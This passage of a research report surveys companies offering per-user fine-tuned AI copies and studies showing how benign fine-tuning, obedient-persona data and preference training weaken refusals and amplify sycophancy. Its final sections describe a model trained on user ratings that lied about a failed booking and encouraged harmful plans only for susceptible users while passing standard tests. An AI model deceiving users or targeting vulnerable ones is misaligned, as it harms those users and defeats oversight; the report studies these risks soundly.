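Balusamy and Mohan wrote a version that always adds in the same order. It removed the variation they had observed in that step and took only 1 to 2.6 percent longer per request. Without such a fix, an investigator could fail to reproduce a dangerous answer that the personal copy did give. The log should therefore include the version and settings of the serving software, though only a saved record of the answer can show for certain what the user saw.

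## Who offers personal copies today?

Only a few companies say they train a model's weights for each user. Personal AI, which started in 2020, and PIN AI, which makes a phone app, are the clearest cases. Engram, which launched in June 2026, trains models for teams and organizations. River AI sells a training tool to developers, and First Person Labs has announced very personal AI without clearly explaining how it works. The best-known chatbots remember their users without training weights for each one.

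### Memory in ChatGPT and Claude

OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory in 2024, which at first held things that users had explicitly told it. ChatGPT began drawing on all of a user's past conversations in April 2025, according to *马斯克前联创洽谈10亿美元巨融，要造一个真正归你的AI* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元. Since an update on June 4, 2026, ChatGPT has gathered details such as the user's job, interests and travel plans into a summary that the user can read and correct. Anthropic let Claude search past chats in August 2025 and a month later added a memory of users' projects, preferences and ways of working.

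A summary that users can read and correct is text, and text normally reaches a model through its prompt. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software, describes the memory in both products as a layer in front of the assistant. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, takes notes on users' preferences and feedback. Both products therefore appear to use prompt-based personalization, with the same weights for everyone who picks the same model. These descriptions come from outsiders, and none explicitly rules out weight changes.

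Harvey, an AI assistant for lawyers, handles personal preferences in a similar way. It saves a memory when a user asks it to or when a prompt signals a preference, and a card then shows exactly what it saved. The company says users can edit or delete each entry. For firm-wide knowledge, though, it is working with Engram on memory that a model learns through training.

### Engram's models for teams

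Engram (2026) launched on June 23 with $98 million in funding and Microsoft, Harvey and Notion as early partners. It trains a pretrained model on a customer's documents and work. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview on an investor's podcast, co-founder Jessy Lin says that the company trains one model per team and does much of the training with adapters. She mentions LoRA, prefixes and sparse architectures as options.

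A prefix works much like the user vector in UserAdapter. Cartridges, earlier research by Engram's chief technology officer, Sabri Eyuboglu, trains a compact cache of keys and values and can leave the base model's weights unchanged. The choice matters for an audit because a tool that screens LoRA matrices couldn't check such a cache. Lin doesn't say which kind each customer gets.

Engram's main selling point is lower cost. Eyuboglu says that when a model reads a 70,000-word contract, about 400 kilobytes of text, its cache can grow past 100 gigabytes. Engram does this reading once, during training, and claims that its models match or outperform the best general models with up to 100 times fewer tokens. Notion co-founder Simon Last reports that in early tests, Engram's models approached the quality of the best models with about ten times fewer tokens. The launch announcement doesn't describe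 the tests behind either figure.

Two months later, most of Engram's work with partners was still at an early stage. *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*, a company profile from the conference organizer AI Engineer, lists Engram's first product as a programming interface for agents in large shared workspaces. Engram was still developing the agents for Notion and the models for Harvey. Its work on Microsoft 365 was still a pilot, so the hundreds of millions of people who use Microsoft's office software are not yet Engram's users.

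Personal copies are part of Engram's plans. Chief executive Dan Biderman says in the Sequoia interview that training for individuals would work too, but teams have collected more material and keep it in better order. He expects everyone's computer and phone to become a useful target for training one day. The company's slogan is that its models are "always training", and General Catalyst's *Our Investment in Engram* (2026), an investor's statement, describes continuous updates by user and team as the vision. Neither gives an interval between updates, so outsiders can't tell how quickly a safety test would go out of date.

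Engram needs access to a model's weights, which is easiest with open models. Several companies can therefore share responsibility for one copy. One develops and tests the base model, Engram changes it, and a third, such as Notion, offers it to users. Engram says that customers own the resulting memories, but doesn't say in its announcement whether they can download the memories or run them without Engram.

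Engram's founders have spoken about the risk of damaging a model, though not specifically about safety. Biderman calls it "pretty hard" to train on so much customer data "without destroying the model". AI Engineer's *Scaling Compute on Context* (2026) summarizes a talk in which co-founder Jack Morris surveyed the available training methods. He warned that continuing a model's pretraining on text generated from private documents can overwrite what it learned earlier, and that the developer may then need another round of training to restore its behavior as an assistant. That behavior includes refusing harmful requests. Morris doesn't say in the talk whether Engram's product uses this method, or whether the extra round would restore every refusal.

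Biderman also prefers to filter the training data as little as possible, arguing that people see plenty of garbage on TikTok without starting to behave badly, and that models should be able to do the same. If this hope about how models learn is wrong, harmful material in a company's workspace could affect the behavior of the model that all its employees use.

More recently, Engram has tried keeping facts outside the weights. In *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), it trained a model to make better use of a fixed set of notes through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points. With this design, someone can correct a wrong fact by editing a note, while the weights store what the model learns about which notes to read and when to check the original documents.

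Engram also helped to build and publish a benchmark, *LAB* (Pereyra and Grupen, 2026), set in an invented law firm with 266 client matters, 9,288 files and 250 tasks. An AI judge grades the answers against a list of criteria for each task. The benchmark measures how well agents find and use a firm's knowledge, so a model could do well on it even if it had lost some of its refusals.

### Personal AI and PIN AI

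Personal AI set out to build "a second you" for each customer. The company's *The Future of AI is Human* (2024) describes a system that keeps each user's data separate and loads that user's model when needed. YesPress' *Personal AI*, a brief company profile, gives the models' size as about 120 million parameters, close to that of the model behind UserAdapter. Personal AI doesn't say whether all its models start from the same base model. If they don't, an auditor has no common starting point for measuring drift.

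A model this small contains little knowledge about the world, so the company combined it with a large general model that supplies the answers the personal one can't. A safety test would have to cover both models and the rule that chooses between them, since a dangerous question that the small model can't answer may go to the large one.

Users can add and remove memories at any time, and can correct the system by editing its answers. The company presents this as learning, but doesn't explain whether an edit starts a training run or only changes a stored record. The difference matters most when a user deletes a memory, because a memory trained into the weights isn't a separate entry that can be removed.

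People other than the owner also talk to some of these models. Personal AI's examples include an immigration lawyer who uses a model to handle inquiries on social media and a stock coach who uses one to discuss stock advice with clients. If such a model drifts, its bad answers reach clients who had no part in training it and may not know what it was trained on. A test that used only the owner's typical questions would miss bad answers to clients' questions.

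The 2024 description may no longer match what the company sells. Its current website lists a "Personal AI memory platform" in early preview for 2026, and YesPress links it to large businesses such as AT&T and Comcast. It is unclear whether the new platform still trains a model for each person.

PIN AI puts the model on the user's own phone. The user picks a small open model, such as a version of DeepSeek or Meta's Llama, and connects accounts such as Gmail so that the assistant can learn from them. Co-founder Davide Crapis told VentureBeat "You own the weights" and said the app includes "privacy-preserving fine-tuning". This is the most direct claim by any of these companies that an ordinary consumer gets a personal copy, but it is only a founder's statement in a launch interview, and he did not say what the training changes, how often it runs or how long it takes on a phone.

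The app tracks how well the model understands its user. This measures personalization, and a model could improve on it while becoming less careful. The founders also want the assistant to act for its owner, for example by buying a friend a gift based on past conversations. Mistakes would then cost money as well as produce bad answers. Since the data stay on the phone, the company can't simply run its own checks on every copy.

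PIN AI reported that it reached more than two million users of an early web version through the messaging service Telegram. They joined before the phone app came out, so the figure doesn't show how many people have their own model weights.

Apple's Personal Voice uses a person's recordings to make a synthetic version of their voice on their own device. It is a possible precedent outside text, but even a long record of safe use would be weak evidence about the safety of personal copies of a chatbot. A speech model only reads out text it is given, and it has no trained refusals that fine-tuning could remove.

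### River AI and First Person Labs

River AI does train weights, but its first product is for developers. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Elon Musk's xAI, presented the startup in June 2026, aiming to give everyone an AI of their own. The product is a preview of a training tool, described in detail by 新智元, that lets customers adapt open models with 35 billion to one trillion parameters using LoRA and reinforcement learning. Customers keep the resulting checkpoint (the saved weights) and can improve it or build it into their own products. Each update happens when a customer starts a training run.

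A developer could use this tool to make a copy for every user of an app, but the tool doesn't do so itself. In River's example, one reinforcement learning run generates about 500 million tokens and costs less than $1,000. One such run for each of a million users could cost up to a billion dollars, nearly as much as the $1.1 billion the company raised in August, according to Axios (2026). Fitting a small adapter to one person's records takes far less computation than such a run, so the example is better evidence of the tool's intended customers than of the price of a personal copy.

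Babuschkin calls the tool a first step and expects personalization and continual learning to follow. The company wants to eventually run private models close to users, on hardware the users own. Verdict reports that the new money will go towards personal AI and tools for developers and companies, but the personal product is still only planned.

Babuschkin wants to align each model with its owner instead of one large model with all of humanity. 新智元 asks who would then look after everybody else's safety. The company's founding team includes Vincent Stark, who previously managed product safety at xAI, but his appointment doesn't show what a customer's model will do after training.

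Hornstein reported in November 2026 that First Person Labs, a seven-month-old startup, wants to make AI more personal than ChatGPT or Claude Code. The company might do this by training weights for each user, or by writing and retrieving notes better. Until it explains its method, it doesn't count as a provider of personal copies. The same goes for Guardian Angel Intelligence, the essayist Gwern's one-person startup, whose stated goals of human "amplification, sovereignty, and self-actualization" don't show whether it trains weights for each user.

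### Products, plans and published tests

| Provider | What exists | Do weights change? | For whom | When it updates | Where it runs and who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Claude | Memory features in use | Apparently not | Each user; Claude also covers teams | As conversations add to the memory | Provider's servers |
| Engram | A first product, and work with partners | Yes, or a trained cache | Teams and organizations | Continuous updates are the goal | Engram trains in data centers; customers own the memory |
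| Personal AI | Per-person models described in 2024; new platform in preview | Yes, in the 2024 system | Each user | Interval not stated | Company loads the model; user controls it |
| PIN AI | Phone app released | Yes, according to a co-founder | Each user | Interval not stated | User's phone; user owns the weights |
| River AI | Preview of a training tool | Yes | Mainly developers | When the customer starts a run | Customer keeps the weights and chooses where to use them |
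| First Person Labs | Company announced | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

None of the four companies that train weights says in its announcements or interviews how many trained copies are in use, how often a copy refuses harmful requests, how it compares with its base model, or whether anyone tests it again after an update. Some do make security claims. Personal AI says it scans automatically for software vulnerabilities and never stores users' passwords for other services, and PIN AI says it keeps login details in a protected part of the system that even the company can't read. These measures can keep intruders away from a user's data, but they don't test what the model will say.

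## Does training on a user's ordinary data weaken safety training?

Training on a user's ordinary data can weaken safety training, though the effect ranges from almost nothing to the loss of most refusals. Refusal rates from providers aren't available, so the evidence comes from models that researchers fine-tuned on public datasets, not on one person's records.

### What harmless datasets did to refusals

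*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* tested the chat version of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune without giving them the weights. The harmless training data included Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. To measure safety, the researchers sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo got the worst rating on about 5 percent of requests and Llama-2 on less than 1 percent. One pass through Alpaca raised these shares to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1 percent for Llama-2, and one pass through Dolly raised them to 23.9 and 12.1 percent.

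Part of the damage came from the training settings. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, repeated the Dolly experiment on Llama-2 and varied the learning rate (the size of each weight update) and the number of examples used for each update. Smaller, steadier updates cut unsafe answers from 16.0 to 4.6 percent, while the model remained about as useful. The data also mattered, as the model gave almost no unsafe answers after training on ORCA, another instruction dataset. These figures come from a crude check that counts any answer containing a refusal phrase as safe.

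*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) is the largest replication on newer models. It covers 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Most of these versions were rank-16 adapters trained on 1,600 examples. In 84 of the 138, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B originally answered 0.7 percent of harmful requests, but it answered between 34 and 59 percent after adapter training on Alpaca, Dolly or a set of programming instructions.

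General instructions weakened safety training the most. Every Alpaca adapter for the seven main models passed the 10-point mark, whereas school mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly changed compliance by only a few points. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where the mathematics problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points. Results also varied between runs on the same data. Changing the random seed, which affects details such as the order of examples, typically shifted the result by 5 points, and once by 26. A provider that trains each user's adapter only once could therefore get quite different results from similar data.

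In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found much less damage from ordinary instructions. They trained adapters for three models, including Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. On a five-point harmfulness scale, where 1 means a clear refusal, the models averaged between 1.00 and 1.69 on three sets of harmful requests, close to their starting scores. Their learning rate was half that of Cao and colleagues and their adapters had rank 8, so gentler training may explain the better results. The two teams also used different judges and versions of the data, and neither tested which of these differences mattered.

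Other results depend on when and how researchers measure safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for four models on five harmless datasets. Safety generally fell during the first two passes through the data and then recovered. Both eight-billion-parameter models finished about as safe as they had started.

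They also found a measurement error that matters for personal copies. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models answered dangerous requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier, marked many of these letters as unsafe. An adapter trained to choose film tags or star ratings could likewise answer a dangerous request with only a tag or a rating, which the classifier could also mark as unsafe. The model would have lost some general ability, but its answers would not help anyone do harm.

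### How a model can recognize harm and still comply

The 2023 paper suggested that a model might forget its safety training, or that training for helpfulness might conflict with it. Later work focuses on how the model begins its answer. According to one account reviewed in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), safety training mostly affects the first few tokens. Since each token depends on those before it, an answer that opens with "I can't" usually continues as a refusal, while one that opens with the first step of a plan usually continues with the plan. Alpaca contains thousands of answers that begin directly, and training on them makes such openings more likely, even though none of the examples concerns anything dangerous.

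Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested this by making fine-tuned models start their answers with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". They gave a version of Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training on 256 examples, then fine-tuned all its weights on 100 Alpaca examples. The resulting model answered 85.7 percent of harmful requests unsafely without the phrase and 34.9 percent with it. For a version with 10,000 extra safety examples, the share fell from 59.6 to 2.1 percent. The phrase contains no information about which requests are dangerous, so much of what the model needed to refuse must have survived the fine-tuning.

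Another account locates refusal in the internal signal that passes between the model's layers. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in this signal. To find the direction, one averages the signals for many harmful requests and subtracts the average for many harmless ones:

r = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless)

Here h is the signal at a chosen token, usually the last one before the answer begins. The further a request's signal lies along r, the more strongly the model tends to refuse.

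Cao and colleagues used a similar measurement to test whether fine-tuned models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They fitted a probe, a simple formula that classifies requests as harmful or harmless from the model's internal signals, on each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the user's request, the probe worked about as well as before in all 138 models, including one that complied with 92 percent of harmful requests.

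The difference appeared a few tokens later, at the last position before the answer. In the models with weakened refusals, the separation there shrank to a median of 38 percent of its original size, compared with 87 percent in the others. Models that answered more of the harmful requests had a smaller separation. The models with weakened refusals evidently still encode that a request is harmful, but the signal that precedes a refusal is weaker. The probe results are correlations, so they can't show that the weaker signal causes the models to comply.

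Guo and colleagues looked for a cause of the weakened safety by copying internal signals from a safe model into its fine-tuned version. Copying the signal after the last layer restored 96.9 percent of the safe model's preference for refusal words over compliant ones. But at that point the model only converts the signal into token probabilities, so the researchers had copied something very close to the answer itself. Their experiment with refusal phrases is better evidence about the cause.

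Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) offer a third explanation in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*. They argue that stock refusals are outliers among the things a model would normally write. They sent two chat models 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests. The most common five-word opening accounted for about 1 percent of the answers to harmless requests and more than 20 percent of the answers to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B's answers to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". In another experiment, a model learned to give a fixed refusal as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence, within about 100 training steps. Refusals so loosely tied to the content of the request may be easy to overwrite with further training.

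Researchers gave pretrained models safety training with either short standard refusals or explanations written for each request, and then continued training them on harmless data. The share of harmful answers from Mistral-7B rose from 24 to 87 percent after the standard refusals and from 11 to 70 percent after the explanations. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 49 to 75 percent and from 29 to 59 percent. The models trained on explanations were safer both before and after the harmless data, but they lost about as much safety as the others. Their loss was clearly smaller only in a third comparison, at 26 points instead of 38. The wording of refusals therefore seems to matter, but it doesn't explain most of the damage.

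### Narrow bad data with broad effects

In the experiments so far, harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests. Training on bad data from one narrow subject can cause a broader change, called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code and found that it then misbehaved on a range of unrelated questions, as recounted in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025).

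Most of what people write to an assistant, such as questions about recipes or travel, doesn't teach a model that bad answers are right. The risk is higher when a system uses the owner's own work as the correct answer. A programmer whose old projects are full of security holes would supply much the same kind of data as the insecure-code experiment. Someone who writes abusive messages or misleading sales pitches would also teach their copy of the model to produce them. Bowen and colleagues (2024, cited by Fraser and colleagues) found that even a small percentage of harmful examples in otherwise harmless data can reduce safety. It is unknown how much harmful material a personal history would have to contain to cause emergent misalignment.

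A user's preference for an obedient assistant could also weaken safety training. In one experiment in the 2023 paper, GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on ten conversations in which the model takes on the identity of an absolutely obedient agent. None contained toxic language, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none. After ten passes through this data, the model gave the worst-rated kind of answer to 87.3 percent of harmful requests, although the test prompts invoked the same obedient identity. A person who enjoys role-play with a servile assistant might build up similar conversations without wanting help with anything harmful. Newer models may be less affected. When Wang and colleagues trained adapters on this kind of data, their three models averaged no more than 1.75 out of 5 for harmfulness.

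### From public datasets to one person's records

A literature search in late 2026 found no experiment that trained adapters on individual users' data and then measured refusals. Papers on personalization discuss the risk, however. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026), which trains adapters for individual users, recommends that the system follow its safety rules even when a user's profile suggests otherwise. Without a direct test, the best guide is a comparison between personal training and the laboratory experiments.

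Personal histories are short, which should limit the damage. The film fans in the phone study had at most 251 records each, compared with the 1,600 examples that Cao and colleagues used. Personal copies also usually use LoRA, which limits changes to the model more than full fine-tuning does. Guo and colleagues varied the amount of data and the training method. They trained models on Alpaca examples and tested them on the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 paper. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers, averaged over two runs.

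| Starting model | Before training | All weights, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with 256 extra safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with 10,000 extra safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with 256 extra safety examples | 0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
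| Qwen2.5-7B with 10,000 extra safety examples | 0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

With LoRA and 100 examples, four of the six models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5 percent of the requests. The results for full fine-tuning look far worse, but the training settings were harsh. They lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 68.6 percent to 55.0 percent after 100 examples and to 28.0 percent after 5,000, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The LoRA results are a better guide to personal copies, and they give some reason for optimism about a single small training run.

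However, in the runs by Cao and colleagues that ended with weakened refusals, compliance had already risen by 9 points after 200 examples, and it rose by 22 points in total. Many personalization methods, including One PEFT Per User and the phone system, also start with training on other people's data, so the user's short history is only the last part of the training. Any safety lost earlier affects every user's copy.

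Training only a low-rank update doesn't prevent the damage either. In the study by Cao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B answered 54 to 84 percent of harmful requests after full fine-tuning on general instructions, and 34 to 59 percent after LoRA training, which is better but still a severe loss. Nobody seems to have tested how methods that train far fewer parameters per person, such as LINEUP, affect refusals.

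Training on the user's own writing probably weakens safety training more. Fraser and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, once with the datasets' answers and once with answers the model had written itself. Training on its own answers did far less damage to its safety, which suggests that unfamiliar text causes much of the damage. A person's emails and essays are also unfamiliar to the model, and learning to imitate them moves it away from its usual way of writing. By contrast, OpenClaw-RL, the system that learns while its user works, can train the model on answers that the model itself would have given after seeing a hint. If the result from the small Llama model carries over, this should do less damage.

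The form of the personal data also matters. Film tags and star ratings resemble the narrow tasks that mostly left refusals unchanged in the study by Cao and colleagues, while conversations with an assistant are closer to Alpaca. A copy trained on its owner's chats may therefore lose more refusals than one trained only to predict ratings, even with the same adapter size and number of examples.

Personal histories also contain few examples of refusals, so training on them does little to reinforce when to refuse. The laboratory experiments on harmless data mostly left out such examples too, so their results already include this effect. In the 2023 paper, adding 250 safety examples to Alpaca reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of worst-rated answers from 31.8 to 21.8 percent. Adding 1,000 did no better, and the rate stayed well above the original model's 5.5 percent. Other protective training methods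 may reduce it further. Training on preferences has a separate problem, which is that the user may reward unsafe answers.

### Training the same copy again

A personal copy may go through many rounds of training, each starting from the previous round's weights. Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, studied this with three models of about one billion weights. They trained one rank-8 adapter per model on three tasks in turn, with 500 examples for each. The tasks, which were classifying central-bank statements, answering school science questions and solving arithmetic problems, came from public benchmarks and stood in for a user's changing needs. The study measured accuracy and drift, but not refusals.

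To measure drift, the researchers kept a fixed set of prompts out of the training data. After each task, they compared the probabilities that the base model and the adapted model gave to the next token:

D = average over prompts of Σ p_k(y) log [ p_k(y) / p₀(y) ]

Here p₀(y) is the base model's probability for token y, p_k(y) is the probability after k rounds of training, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. D is zero if the two models' predictions are identical and grows as they diverge.

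| Model | After bank statements | After science questions | After arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.02 | 3.68 | 8.02 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.49 | 0.66 | 3.80 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 0.47 | 0.37 | 3.27 |

Training on arithmetic caused the biggest jump in every model, even when the researchers reversed the order and put arithmetic first. It also left Gemma and Llama 24 and 26 percentage points worse at arithmetic than they were before any fine-tuning. The training answers contained only the final number, so the models may have stopped working through the steps.

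In both orders, models that had drifted further tended to be less accurate, but the correlation was strong in the original order (−0.85) and weak in the reversed one (−0.29). D also covers only the first token after the prompt. Refusals usually begin there, so a measure like this could detect a loss of refusals, but it would also rise after a harmless change of format, such as starting every answer with a number. To tell the two apart, a provider would have to send the copy harmful requests and read its answers.

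The number of training rounds predicted drift poorly. Qwen's drift fell slightly after the second task, then rose almost ninefold after the third. A copy that trains every night could stay close to its base model for weeks and then change sharply after one day of unusual data.

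## What happens to safety when a model is tuned to one person's preferences?

Preference training carries its own risk because the user may reliably prefer answers that a careful assistant shouldn't give. The best-studied example is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users when they need correcting. If a provider trains one model on many people's choices, those who dislike flattery can outweigh those who enjoy it. If a personal copy is trained on one person's choices, no one else's choices can offset any taste for flattery that person has.

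### From everyone's choices to one person's

Developers usually fit a reward model's scores to people's choices with the Bradley-Terry model. In this model, the probability that someone prefers answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(y⁺ over y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to question x, and σ is the same function as in the DPO formula. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen, and an answer that scores 2.2 higher than the other has a 90 percent chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A pooled reward model fits one set of scores to everyone's choices. To build an individual reward model, a developer runs the same training on the choices of a single user, u, and gets a separate set of scores, r_u.

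Suppose ten people compare comments on their own writing, and each pair consists of a flattering comment and a frank one. Nine of them choose flattery 20 percent of the time, and the tenth chooses it 90 percent of the time. If all ten make equally many choices, flattery wins

(9 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.90) / 10 = 27 percent

of the comparisons. The pooled reward model therefore scores the flattering comment lower, by ln(0.73/0.27) = 0.99. A reward model fitted to the tenth person alone scores it higher, by ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20.

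These scores take effect when an assistant trains on them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze training that raises the reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In its ideal form, such training gives each answer the probability

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( s · r(x, y) )

where π₀ is the probability before training and s sets how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If the assistant originally flatters in 30 percent of its comments and s is 1, the pooled scores reduce this to 14 percent, while the tenth person's scores raise it to 79 percent. With s at 2, the figures are 6 and 97 percent. The tenth person's copy would then flatter even more often than its owner chose flattery.

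### The personalization tax

Pooling overrules harmless tastes too, which is a good reason to want individual reward models. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of predicting users' choices, including an existing reward model that they left unchanged. They built most of the others on Llama-2-7B and used three datasets. In Personal-LLM, eight existing reward models stand in for users. P-SOUPS has six invented users with opposing preferences on expertise, level of detail and style. TL;DR contains five human annotators' choices between summaries of Reddit posts.

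The table shows how often each method predicted a user's choice correctly with the largest training set. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Method | Personal-LLM | TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, unchanged | 62% | 65% | 51% |
| Three similar past choices in the prompt | 51% | 49% | 48% |
| Pooled reward model | 74% | 64% | 49% |
| Pooled, with the user's ID in the prompt | 72% | 61% | 50% |
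| Individual reward model for each user | 86% | 62% | 80% |
| Variational preference learning, which infers a hidden profile from the user's choices | 74% | 64% | 62% |
| Group preference optimization, a shared module that learns from a few examples | 81% | 59% | 51% |
| Shared reward model with a learned vector for each user | 88% | 68% | 86% |

Individual reward models helped most where users disagreed. The TL;DR annotators mostly agreed, so individual models could add little. One simulated user in Personal-LLM sided with the majority only 33 percent of the time. The pooled model predicted that user's choices correctly in 35 percent of cases, which is worse than guessing, while the individual model was correct in 71 percent.

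To measure any performance lost to personalization, the researchers used RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. They started from the existing reward model, already trained in safety and reasoning, and trained it further on each dataset. They report detailed results for three of the methods.

| Further training | Personal-LLM: safety | Personal-LLM: reasoning | TL;DR: safety | TL;DR: reasoning | P-SOUPS: safety | P-SOUPS: reasoning |
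|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 84% | 92% | 84% | 92% | 84% |
| Pooled | 83% | 75% | 87% | 83% | 70% | 58% |
| Pooled, with user ID | 83% | 75% | 93% | 83% | 70% | 54% |
| Individual | 88% | 83% | 93% | 84% | 82% | 77% |

Dong and colleagues call the loss a personalization tax and put it at up to 20 percent on safety and reasoning. But the largest losses they report for individual reward models are 10 points of safety and 7 of reasoning, both on P-SOUPS. On TL;DR, the individual models' scores stayed stable. The pooled model lost more safety than the individual ones on every dataset, including 22 points on P-SOUPS. Most of this loss therefore seems to come from further preference training in general, and fitting the model to one person reduced it. The pooled model probably did poorly on P-SOUPS because the users' preferences contradicted each other. After training on all of them,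 it predicted their choices no better than chance, so the training disrupted its old scores without teaching it much.

This is only partly reassuring. The P-SOUPS users disagreed about style and detail, and none asked for harmful answers. A user who prefers harmful answers could cause a larger loss. The table also gives only one figure per dataset for all the individual models, which could hide one bad model among several good ones. The only real people in the study were the five TL;DR annotators, whose data did the least damage.

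The study also tested only reward models and did not train an assistant on their scores. An assistant might lose less safety than its reward model, because other parts of its training can limit the loss. It might also lose more, because training against a reward model tends to exploit errors in the scores. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* and later studies like it measured refusals in finished assistants, but those assistants had been trained on ordinary text rather than on reward scores.

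No later study appears to have repeated the before-and-after test on newer models. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested personalized reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B, but measured only how well they predicted which answer suited a user. Their highest accuracy in any subject area was 67.6 percent, compared with 72 to 76 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, which had no information about the user. Human annotators rated even the unsuitable answers at least 4.3 out of 5 on average for helpfulness and harmlessness, so the benchmark can't show whether personalization makes a reward model more tolerant of harmful answers.

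Few users would supply enough choices to train a reward model from scratch. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) found that individual reward models performed poorly when trained on few answers because they couldn't learn from other users. When Dong and colleagues had only 30 choices from a new user in Personal-LLM, further training lowered the pooled model's accuracy from 74 to 71 percent, while the shared module that learns from examples reached 83 percent. A practical service would probably take most of its reward model from other people's data, so their preferences would still partly offset the user's own. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which proposes a method of this kind, warns that a reward model trained only on one user's past feedback could amplify that person's extremes, but it doesn't present this as a measured result.

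### Do people reward agreement?

The example with ten people assumed that most of them prefer frankness. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using a language model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user in three collections of human choices. In HH-RLHF, a collection from crowdworkers, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5 percent of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points for votes from Arena, the website that Fradkin and colleagues used, and 1.5 points for Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. Much of this preference for agreement was reasonable because the user's claim was correct in those cases.

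The collections differed more when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter. In those cases the gap was 23.4 points on Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, while the HH-RLHF crowdworkers judged answers as if they had written the requests. This pattern fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people reward agreement most when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they share any mistake in it. The owner of a personal copy always writes the prompts. But the three collections also differ in their participants, instructions and models, so the comparison supports the conjecture only weakly.

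Pooled reward models do not always discourage agreement with a user's mistakes either. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they used public reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers then made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

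### Training on the user's approval

Many services collect thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, a simpler signal than a choice between two answers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on such ratings from simulated users. The model had already been safety-trained and at first almost always behaved well. In one setting, users asked it to book a trip but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. Since users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, it talked with users tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and learned to encourage those who gave good ratings for encouragement.

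The researchers then made only some of the simulated users in the second setting susceptible, meaning that they approved when the model encouraged their harmful plans. These users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when susceptible users made up just 2 percent of the population, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else suitable advice. The result was the same with a different cue that didn't indicate gullibility. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original.

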